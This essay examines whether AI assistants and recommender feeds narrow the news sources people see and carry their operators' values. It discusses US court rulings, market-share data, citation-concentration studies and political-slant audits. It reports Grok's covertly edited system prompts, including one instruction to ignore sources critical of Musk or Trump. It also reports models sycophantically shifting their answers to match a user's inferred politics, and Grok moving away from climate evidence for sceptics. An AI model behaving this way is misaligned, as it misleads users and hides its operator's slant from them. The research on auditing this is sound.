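If someone who reads one British newspaper asks about the dispute between Ethiopia and Egypt over a dam on the Nile, an assistant can read a paper from Addis Ababa in Amharic and one from Cairo in Arabic, then summarise both in English. Very few people could do that themselves. As Lazar and colleagues point out, a user can simply ask for such variety.

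The results on search and social media make this plausible, but applying them to assistants is a guess. A user can stumble on an unfamiliar outlet among the links on a search page, but not if an assistant has left it out of the answer. An assistant that starts from the first few results in an English-language index may never reach the paper in Addis Ababa. A user who sees only one sentence from an outlet in a summary also learns less about it than a reader would, because the user doesn't see what else its editors thought important that day. Users do benefit when the assistant searches widely and shows where it searched.

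### Different feeds with the same gaps

A recommender seems poorly suited to spreading one set of values because it shows each person a different selection, whereas a newspaper owner can put the same front page in front of every reader.

Judge Edward Davila put the sceptics' view bluntly when he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform that shows someone a string of cat videos, he wrote, has no opinion about cats. He was ruling on provisions of California's SB 976 that stop platforms from giving children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google had asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to block them, arguing that the feeds were their own speech. Davila refused in the court's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

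Yet Davila also says that each company removes or demotes posts under its own written rules before its software predicts what a particular user will like. Everyone's feed therefore comes from the same reduced pool.

Suppose 1,000 posts discuss a new medicine and the operator's rules remove 40, some false and some merely ahead of the official advice. Each user gets 20 of the remaining 960. Even if the software picked at random, two users would have less than one post in common on average (20 × 20 ÷ 960 ≈ 0.4). A researcher comparing their feeds would find great variety, but none of the 40 would appear in any feed. To detect the removal, the researcher would have to compare the feeds with the original 1,000 posts, which outsiders rarely have.

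Values can also enter after the first filter. X makes different predictions for each user but uses the same weights for everyone to turn those predictions into a score. It also applies visibility rules after ranking, so not every feed simply reflects the user's preferences once the first filter has been applied.

The same thing can happen in an assistant's prose. Suppose a tenant, a landlord and a student each ask whether their city should cap rents. The tenant gets an answer about monthly bills, the landlord gets one about returns, and the student gets an essay outline. If training has led the model to treat the effect on people still looking for a flat as a side issue, all three answers may leave it out. The different wording makes this shared omission harder to notice.

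Personalised output can reflect one operator's values in what it omits. The sceptics are right that this usually gives the operator less influence than sending everyone the same message, because an operator that gives people what they want can't easily urge them all towards the same candidate. Users also welcome many omissions, such as spam, and an omission common to everyone's feeds matters much less to a person who also gets news elsewhere.

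### Compelled balance and the First Amendment

Even people who accept all this may fear a legal requirement for balance more than the problem it is meant to fix. A government that can require balance can also decide what counts as balanced, and US courts have treated that power as the greater danger for half a century.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' association, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972, and the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate to a free reply, as prominently placed as the attack and up to the same length. The paper refused to print one, and Tornillo sued.

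His side argued, in terms familiar to supporters of media plurality law, that a few owners controlled the news, only 4% of large cities still had effective competition between papers, and starting a new paper cost too much for dissenters. The Supreme Court set out these points over several pages and did not reject them, but it still struck down the law unanimously. It reasoned that an order to print something interferes with a newspaper in the same way as an order not to print it. Printing replies also takes money and space, so a cautious editor might avoid criticising candidates at all. That point is weak for an assistant, which needs almost no money or space to add a paragraph. But the Court added that the law would fail even if replies were free, because choosing what goes into a paper is the editor's job.

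Fifty years later, the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The Court struck down neither law and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they use their own standards to choose and order posts in their main feeds, and that Texas could not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

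A US law requiring an assistant to balance its answers, like the internal pluralism duties under discussion in Europe, would very probably face the same objection. *Moody* does not rule out other remedies. The Supreme Court mentioned competition law as a legitimate way to protect access to many sources, and a ban on exclusive default contracts, for example, would not require an assistant to say anything. The Court also distinguished the rule requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, which it had upheld in 1997 because the rule aimed to preserve those stations, not to change the mix of opinions.

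#### Algorithms that only follow the user

In a footnote, the majority in *Moody* said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying the platform's own content standards. It added that Facebook's and YouTube's standards contain many "user-agnostic judgments", which show up in their main feeds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which posts those are.

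Lower courts have disagreed. Davila held that the First Amendment protects written standards because they express moral judgements, but that predicting what a user will like expresses nothing. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, judges in Washington, DC, and New York have also relied on the footnote in cases against Meta and TikTok. In a 2024 case about a child's death, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia instead treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* explains that this counted against TikTok because US law shields platforms from liability for their users' speech but not for their own.

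In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that Davila's order bases a rule on a question that *Moody* left undecided. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, says the order harms the platforms' rights and children's ability to find lawful content. The companies have appealed, and Davila declined to suspend the provisions during the appeal (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). The appeals court may prefer a less absolute test. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier ruling in the dispute, the Ninth Circuit placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express the platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. That spectrum describes X's code better than the comparison to a mirror does.

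The sceptical argument that a personalised feed only reflects its user, and so carries none of its operator's values, conflicts with the position the companies took in court. They argued that their choices about what to show are expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect them, but choices that expressive can also slant what people see. If feeds only reflected their users, the operators would have little free speech claim against regulation.

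#### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

No appeals court has yet decided whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In the first major case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 the trial judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties settled in January 2026. *The Listener's First Amendment* contrasts the *Garcia* ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's output, as though it were a publisher's speech.

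Several free speech advocates think the First Amendment should protect AI outputs. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that the Constitution protects many chatbot outputs. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without such protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration.

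These are strong reasons to keep officials from interfering with AI answers, but they are not evidence that operators use their own freedom well. Barthold's second argument also depends on the assumption that developers' choices shape what users read.

### A government defines neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

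Supporters of Trump's executive order on "woke" AI see the government as a customer setting terms for what it buys. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and told vendors they could meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. The order also cites real failures, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

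Critics say the government is writing its own politics into the definition of neutral, and much in the order's text supports them. DEI is the only dogma it names, and it counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Suppose a federal analyst asks a model why applicants with certain surnames get fewer interviews. An answer that lists unconscious bias among the possible causes may be true, as the first principle requires, but violate the second. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's, which treated discriminatory AI as the problem to prevent.

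*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to write those principles into new contracts for language models, and the Department of Energy (2026) has passed the requirement on to its own buyers. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would let officials test models against the government's own benchmarks. The privacy group EPIC and its partners object that the clause leaves the requirements undefined, so an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics. A company that failed to meet the requirements could lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model.

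The order does not dictate what a private user's assistant may answer, and its disclosure route is milder than the rhetoric around it. But developers sell much the same models to agencies and to the public, so a change made to win a contract could easily reach everyone. This is the best American example of what the sceptics fear. It is still a poor argument for leaving a dominant assistant alone, because a government that wants friendlier answers can get them more easily when it has to pressure only one company.

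## Are people relying on one assistant and fewer sources?

Pressure on one company would change what most people read only if most people got their information through its assistant. Very few people get their news that way so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a survey of dozens of countries, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source.

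Chatbot use for news is high (18%) among people who follow the news most closely, and they probably have plenty of other sources. It is also higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). A 20-year-old who starts with a chatbot may never get into the habit of visiting news sites, but one year's survey can't show whether that happens.

Search engines and social media still send many more people to news sites than chatbots do. Across 27 countries, 19% of people say they always or often click through to a news source from a search engine, 17% from social media and 4% from a chatbot. The gap is mostly because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news. Direct visits made up about half of all visits to news articles in Ofcom's 2021 tracking data.

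However, the Reuters Institute asked about standalone chatbots, and many people now get AI answers from ordinary searches without choosing to. Google's AI Overviews appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to Similarweb data in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, while Interface puts the figure above 60%. Google doesn't show them for many questions about breaking news, but it does for background questions. People therefore get more news through AI than the 10% suggests, though nobody knows how much more.

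### One assistant or several

ChatGPT is the largest assistant on every measure, but its share depends on what is counted. It had 46.4% of users worldwide at the end of May 2026, according to the Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) put it at 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October. The research firm Graphite estimated that it had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

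Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of web visits falling from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026, though it had partly recovered by September. Fortune (2026) reported a similar fall in ChatGPT's share of app use, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. But ChatGPT's smaller share doesn't mean that each person uses more assistants, since half the population could use only ChatGPT and the other half only Gemini.

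Surveys and usage data seem to conflict on how many assistants each person uses. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), based on the same survey, reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, and smaller shares Grok, Claude and Character.ai. The seven figures add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user has used a little over two. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a more tech-savvy group, 82.4% used two or more.

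Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), which measures app use, found nearly the reverse. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of US users relied on one chatbot app, 11% on two and 3% on three or more. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) found both patterns in the same people, who had used an average of 4.2 chatbots but used a median of just one every day.

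In February, an Apptopia executive concluded from the company's data that people were "building workflows around specific products" (PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*). The July count suggests that most people weren't. Still, 86% probably overestimates how many people depend on one assistant, because someone whose only chatbot app is ChatGPT may also use Copilot on a work laptop and Google's AI answers in a browser.

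People can also use two assistants without checking one against the other. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% deliberately sent different tasks to different ones. A person who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about politics still gets political answers from only one assistant, so they are no more likely to notice an omission than someone who uses a single assistant for everything.

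People do switch assistants, however. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, Sensor Tower, 2026) describes a surge in US uninstalls of ChatGPT in March, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War. Many of these users appeared to move to Claude, whose developer had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Users will evidently leave over a company's values when its decision is in the news, but a slant in an assistant's answers is much harder for them to see.

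### The overlap nobody has measured

The companies with the most popular assistants mostly don't run the largest feeds. OpenAI has the leading assistant but no large social network. Meta has very large feeds, but only 14% of US adults had ever used its Meta AI chatbot in February, before it launched Muse. X and Grok share an owner, but 8% of adults had ever used Grok, and Apptopia found that Grok's daily US users fell by 28.2% between April and June. Google, which owns Search, YouTube and Gemini, is the company most likely to be choosing several kinds of content for the same person.

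No one knows how many people are in that position, and audience totals aren't enough to work it out. If 60% of adults use a company's feed and 50% use its assistant, the share who use both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Even the exact share would be a poor measure of dependence, because it would include someone who scrolls for two hours a day and asks the assistant one question a month.

To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow the same people across phones, computers and televisions and record which company selected each post, ad, video and answer. Each company has only part of that record, and no public dataset appears to combine the parts. Reassuringly, The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, so most of them can get selections from at least two companies.

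### Measuring how narrow the sources are

Even someone who uses one assistant could get a wide range of sources through it. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares, can measure concentration among the outlets an assistant cites, just as it does among companies in a market. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same score.

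| Outlet (invented figures) | Readers' visits | First assistant's citations | Second assistant's citations | Both assistants, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 4,350 | 4,350 | 3,725 |

The readers' visits have a concentration score of 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000, the same as 3.3 outlets with equal shares. The first assistant's citations score 4,350, the same as 2.3 such outlets, which makes them 1.45 times as concentrated as the visits. A person who splits their questions between both assistants gets a wider range of outlets than either offers alone, but a narrower range than readers find for themselves.

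If one company owns both A and B, their shares have to be added before squaring. The visits then score 5,400, the first assistant's citations score 7,350, and the ratio falls to 1.36.

Applying the same calculation to October's web visits gives the market for assistants a score of just under 4,000, equivalent to about two and a half competitors of equal size.

### Citations in 77 countries

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, the broadest study so far, Carragher and Carley (2026) used Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news outlets. They added estimates of each site's traffic and calculated an HHI for each of the 77 countries where they could identify at least five owners. Then they compared each outlet's traffic with how often seven AI systems cited it.

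Most of the citation counts come from the marketing data company Ahrefs, which records how five systems answer questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes. For all five, citations were more concentrated than traffic. The table gives the median country's ratio of citation HHI to traffic HHI.

| System | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
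| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Gemini's citations were more concentrated than traffic in only 65 of 76 countries, and Grok's in only 51. Search Arena, a smaller dataset of real users' questions, also included Perplexity and an OpenAI model. Its ratios by outlet ranged from 1.60 to 1.76, but it covered so few countries that they provide only weak support.

The systems also tended to favour the same outlets, with a correlation of 0.65 between two systems' rankings. A shared preference for popular sites doesn't fully explain this. The typical correlation between a system's ranking of outlets and their ranking by traffic was 0.51, so if traffic were the only thing two systems' rankings had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51). The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

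A second assistant is therefore not an independent check on the first. Carragher and Carley still conclude that consulting several systems gives a reader meaningfully more diversity than consulting one. Both findings can be true because averaging two different lists of citations always gives a lower HHI than the average of their separate scores, as in the invented example, but the reduction shrinks as the lists overlap more.

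The language of a question also affects which sources the systems cite. When Search Arena users asked in their country's own language, the systems cited its state-controlled media 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations in those answers, compared with 6.0% when the question was in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. The imbalance comes mainly from the systems citing commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict, at 0.61 times their expected share, while they cited state-controlled outlets about as often as expected.

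#### AI Overviews compared with a merger

In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Twelve state attorneys general had challenged the deal. Carragher and Carley estimate that combining the two groups raises the concentration of US news traffic by 9.9%.

They then consider what would happen if all organic search traffic (visits from unpaid search results) went through Google AI Overviews. They redistribute those visits in proportion to how often AI Overviews cite each outlet. Concentration would rise by 33.3% in the US, about 3.4 times the effect of the merger, and by 26.3% in the median country.

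The scenario assumes that outlets get more traffic when AI assistants cite them more, but Carragher and Carley say they can't yet conclude this. They quote an estimate that readers click on only about one in twenty AI citations, so an outlet that an assistant cites constantly might gain few visitors.

The scenario also assumes that AI Overviews handle every search. If they handled four in ten, and those searches were typical, concentration would rise by at most about 13% (0.4 × 33.3%). That could still exceed the effect of the merger, but the actual rise could be much smaller, particularly since Google often omits AI Overviews from searches about breaking news.

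Even if the percentages are right, they measure two different things. After the merger, one board can replace the editors of both CBS News and CNN. If AI Overviews send more readers to CNN, its competitors lose visitors but keep control of their reporting. But the HHI here counts only outlets and their owners, so it leaves out Google's influence over which outlets people see.

Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable because, as Carragher and Carley point out, AI systems are built to cite few sources. An answer with three links leaves out the fourth-best article. Readers still see fewer outlets, but a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a system unreasonably prefers well-known ones.

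Ahrefs' questions are mostly in English and weighted towards the United States, which could make citations in a country such as Poland look narrower than they are. When Carragher and Carley looked only at outlets that publish in English, the median gap between citations and traffic fell from 537 to 424 HHI points. They could identify owners for only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited outlets, so the results by owner are less certain. They describe their AI findings as hypotheses for longer studies to test.

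### A hundred questions about British news

A smaller British study shows which outlets gain and lose. In October and November 2025, Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews 100 news questions that Anthropic's Claude had generated. The study covered more than 2,500 links, and IPPR's *Revealed* calls it a "small-scale experiment".

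On average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to the outlet it cited most, according to Interface. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that *The Guardian* received 37% of Gemini's publisher citations and 27% of ChatGPT's. *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers (*ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*), compared with 4% for *The Telegraph* and 1% for *The Sun* (City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*).

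The BBC, Britain's most popular news source, was missing from ChatGPT and Gemini but appeared often in Perplexity and AI Overviews. A person who used Perplexity as well as ChatGPT would therefore have gained the BBC as a source. Google runs both Gemini and AI Overviews, so even two products from one company can select different sources. OpenAI said it was respecting the BBC's choice not to let ChatGPT use its content. *The Guardian*, by contrast, has licensing agreements with AI companies.

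In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen used the study's top ten outlets for each AI tool to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. All four tools were far more concentrated than any of the routes by which people in Britain reached news in 2017, whether directly or through search, aggregators or social media. *The Guardian*'s 37% share alone would add 1,369 points to Gemini's score.

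Nielsen warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Most of the 2017 data came from software that tracked what real people read, whereas the AI figures came from questions written by a model. Real users might ask more about their football club or local council, and so bring in other outlets. The IPPR study was also a single run, and AI answers can change from one run to the next. The difference is in the same direction as Carragher and Carley's results, but its size could be misleading.

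### Where assistants actually send people

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) estimates how many visitors each AI platform sends to 8,082 news and media sites, instead of relying on invented questions. In 2025, visits from organic search were as concentrated as if they were split equally among about 175 sites (an HHI of 57). The equivalent was about 60 sites for Grok (an HHI of 166) and 21 for Perplexity (475), with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in between.

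AI traffic was thus three to eight times as concentrated as search traffic, a much larger gap than Carragher and Carley found. Part of the difference is probably that Carragher and Carley compared citations with all visits to a site, including direct visits, which tend to favour famous brands. In Nielsen's 2017 data, direct access was the most concentrated online route. Grok spread its sources most widely in both studies.

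AI platforms sent people to fewer sources, but those sources scored 13% to 33% better on a rating of factual reliability than the sites people reached through search. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of AI visits but only 1.7% of search visits, while newspapers received 6% to 13% of AI visits and 23.6% of search visits. Part of the difference may come from what people ask, since they may ask a chatbot about a drug's side effects but use a search engine to find last night's score.

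AI search can also find sites that ordinary search misses. Zhou and colleagues point to an earlier audit in which 37% of the sites that AI systems cited didn't appear in traditional search results. An assistant can therefore lead one person to a wider range of sites while sending its users as a group to fewer sites overall.

Publishers also affect the range of sources by blocking AI platforms. By December 2025, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked at least one platform from retrieving their pages. Depending on the platform, 85% to 97% of the sites blocking it had high reliability ratings. Blocking Perplexity cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46% to 48%, and the lost visits went mostly to other sites of similar size. Because large publishers block most often, other large publishers gained the most.

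This supports the worry that letting publishers opt out of Google's AI answers, as the UK's competition authority has proposed, could leave those answers with fewer sources. But blocking explains only part of the narrowing in sources. The HHI of Perplexity's traffic rose from about 260 when it first appeared in the data to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the pool of sites open to it became only slightly more concentrated. The rest must come from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users ask and click.

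### Beyond the news

These studies count links, mostly to news sites, but links don't fully show where an answer came from. A model can repeat what it learned in training without citing anyone, or cite five outlets and take nearly everything from one. An assistant could also draw on a wide range of news sources and still recommend the same few films to everyone. None of the studies measures how many different films, songs or products an assistant recommends, or whether different assistants recommend the same ones.

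Huang reports that AI assistants account for more than 1.5% of visits to Walmart and Target, and a smaller share at Amazon, which limits AI companies' access to its site. These figures show which stores people reach through an assistant, but not how many products the assistant considered first.

There is even less data on advertising. The number of ads that ChatGPT showed grew more than sevenfold between March and May 2026. To find out whether one company is narrowing the range of advertisers a person sees, researchers would need to compare that person's ads in the assistant with those in their feeds and on other websites.

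## Do an assistant's values change what its users think?

A narrow range of sources or products matters most if it changes what people believe. One AI's values can spread through everything it selects only if three conditions hold. The model has to favour some positions consistently, both in what it writes and in the posts and articles it picks. Rival models have to share the slant, or people could escape it by switching. And exposure has to change people's opinions for more than a few hours. Researchers have tested each condition separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

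### A slant that changes with the user

Researchers usually measure a model's political slant by giving it a questionnaire and placing its answers on a left-right scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on all three. The longest had 1,540 questions from Pew surveys that Democrats and Republicans had also answered. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of those questions.

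Törnberg and Schimmel then added a few words identifying the person asking as a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, so most of each model's answers were now closer to Republicans'. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

That asymmetry arises partly because a share that starts at 75% has little room to rise. But when the models were given no identity for the asker and had to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear, they also chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. When asked who the asker probably was, they nearly always guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, but a questionnaire may partly measure what a model expects questionnaire writers to want.

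Few people state their party before asking a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) therefore used 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed their politics through small talk, asked about a topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The six systems behaved very differently on abortion. The table's last column gives each system's average position on climate change in conversations with strongly sceptical users, where 10 is the scientific consensus.

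| System | Behaviour on abortion | Climate answers to sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Answers everyone and moves towards the user's view | 9.98 |
| Claude | Answers 35% of the time for strong conservatives, 5% or less for others | 9.82 |
| Gemma (Google) | Refuses almost everyone | 9.47 |
| DeepSeek | Mostly refuses, otherwise follows the user | 9.97 |
| Mistral | Mostly refuses, otherwise gives liberal answers | 9.97 |
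| Grok | Mostly refuses, otherwise follows conservatives and gives liberals answers near the middle | 6.78 |

Grok scored 9.64 on climate change when the user had revealed nothing, so it moved away from the evidence to suit the sceptics. Gemma wouldn't answer sceptics in roughly half of cases, and its score leaves those cases out. All six systems readily adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, which suggests their restraint on politics comes from developers' choices.

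These results undermine the simplest worry, that an assistant spreads a single set of values, since a model that gives conservatives conservative answers and liberals liberal ones isn't doing that. But each system applies its own rules to everyone, and those rules reflect value judgments about which questions are settled and who deserves a straight answer. Users who see only their own conversations can't tell when the system would have refused to answer someone with different politics.

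*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which people rated models' answers on US politics. They perceived a leftward slant in many of the answers and preferred the more neutral ones.

### Slant from training and slant from orders

A model can develop a slant without anyone intending it. It learns first from text, then from people who rank its answers. These raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users. The raters also use their own judgement when they apply the developer's rules.

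An assistant's owner can also have its answers slanted deliberately. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, which can within minutes change the answers everyone gets. There were several examples of this with Grok in 2025.

In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI withdrew the instruction and later said a code update had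 made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

The clearest case of an owner ordering a change came that same week. Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates.

xAI disowned the February and May changes, so they show that one employee can alter a chatbot's politics, but not that Musk wanted them to. All of these episodes were also crude enough for users to spot quickly. A slight change of emphasis might have gone unnoticed.

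Timoneda found a less obvious change by running the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most in favour), Grok 3 scored 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives, adapting to the views of both groups. Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives, but its scores with strong liberals fell to between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have barely changed. The shift matches Musk's public statements, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training.

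The same doubt applies to Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban in 2019, while Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that software for classifying political text rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly supportive of conservatives, and Wikipedia's as almost certainly not. That seems too confident, since a liberal could use the same phrase as a plain description. The study examines whether such differences come from favouring a party, exaggerating everyone's ideology or Musk's politics. They would reflect the owner's slant only if they came from Musk's politics.

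Outsiders may be able to detect when an assistant has been told to slant its answers by comparing those answers over time. *Don't Change My View* (2025) rewrote Grok 4's public system prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and its auditing method appeared to detect the change. The paper tested only one such rewrite, which was a strong one.

### From answers to rankings

A model's slant could reach X's feed through the labels Grok gives to posts, even though the ranker can't read them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that these labels include a post's political inclination, and that X's released code doesn't define "political inclination" or terms such as "slop".

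Suppose a feed draws on 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning posts of equal quality, and the model wrongly labels 10 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning posts as low quality. If the system drops the mislabeled posts, 90 of the remaining 170, or 53%, are left-leaning. Outsiders could check for such a gap only if they had the labels Grok assigned to posts, and the code contains only the labels' names.

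In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly pick ten posts out of 100, using only the text. When the posts came from X, all three picked posts by left-leaning authors more often than their 18% share of the pool would predict. Right-leaning authors made up 43% of the pool.

That looks like a slant carrying over from answers to rankings, but the method could also explain it. Two other language models had guessed the politics of the people who wrote the posts, partly from the posts themselves. The wording that led one of those models to label a writer left-wing could also have led the ranking model to pick the post.

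A second test in November 2026 avoided this by using 10,000 posts from 1,000 survey respondents who had stated their own politics. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found that left-leaning authors were still over-represented, by 3.8 percentage points, but so were right-leaning authors, by 2.6. Centrists were under-represented by 4.9 points and centre-right authors by 2.4.

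Part of this is because the models tended to pick long, negative, opinionated posts about news and social issues. Once the researchers allowed for topic, length and tone, the difference for right-leaning authors was no longer statistically significant, but all three models still favoured left-leaning authors. The models may therefore also have a small political preference, though an author's ideology accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in what they picked, compared with 4.4% for a post's topic. Asking for "controversial" or "informative" posts produced demographic skews about three times as large as asking for "engaging" or "popular" ones.

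Models show a stronger preference when they choose between news outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues gave twelve models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about each of 3,855 events (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the outlet's name often mattered more than the article. When the researchers swapped the names, right-leaning stories that appeared to come from left-leaning or centrist outlets did much better. Telling the models not to be biased barely reduced the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

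Khan and colleagues had found the same order of preference when they asked which outlets had higher journalistic standards, so the models may be responding to reputation as much as to politics. The effect on someone whose preferred paper the assistant skips is the same whatever the reason.

The political effect looks smaller in actual use. Zhou and colleagues scored the news sites that assistants sent people to in 2025 from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Sites reached through ordinary search averaged −0.43, almost the same as Gemini's −0.42 and Perplexity's −0.41, while Claude's averaged −0.72. These averages depend on what people asked and clicked as well as what the models selected, and they could hide a slant on particular topics.

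### Would another company's model be different?

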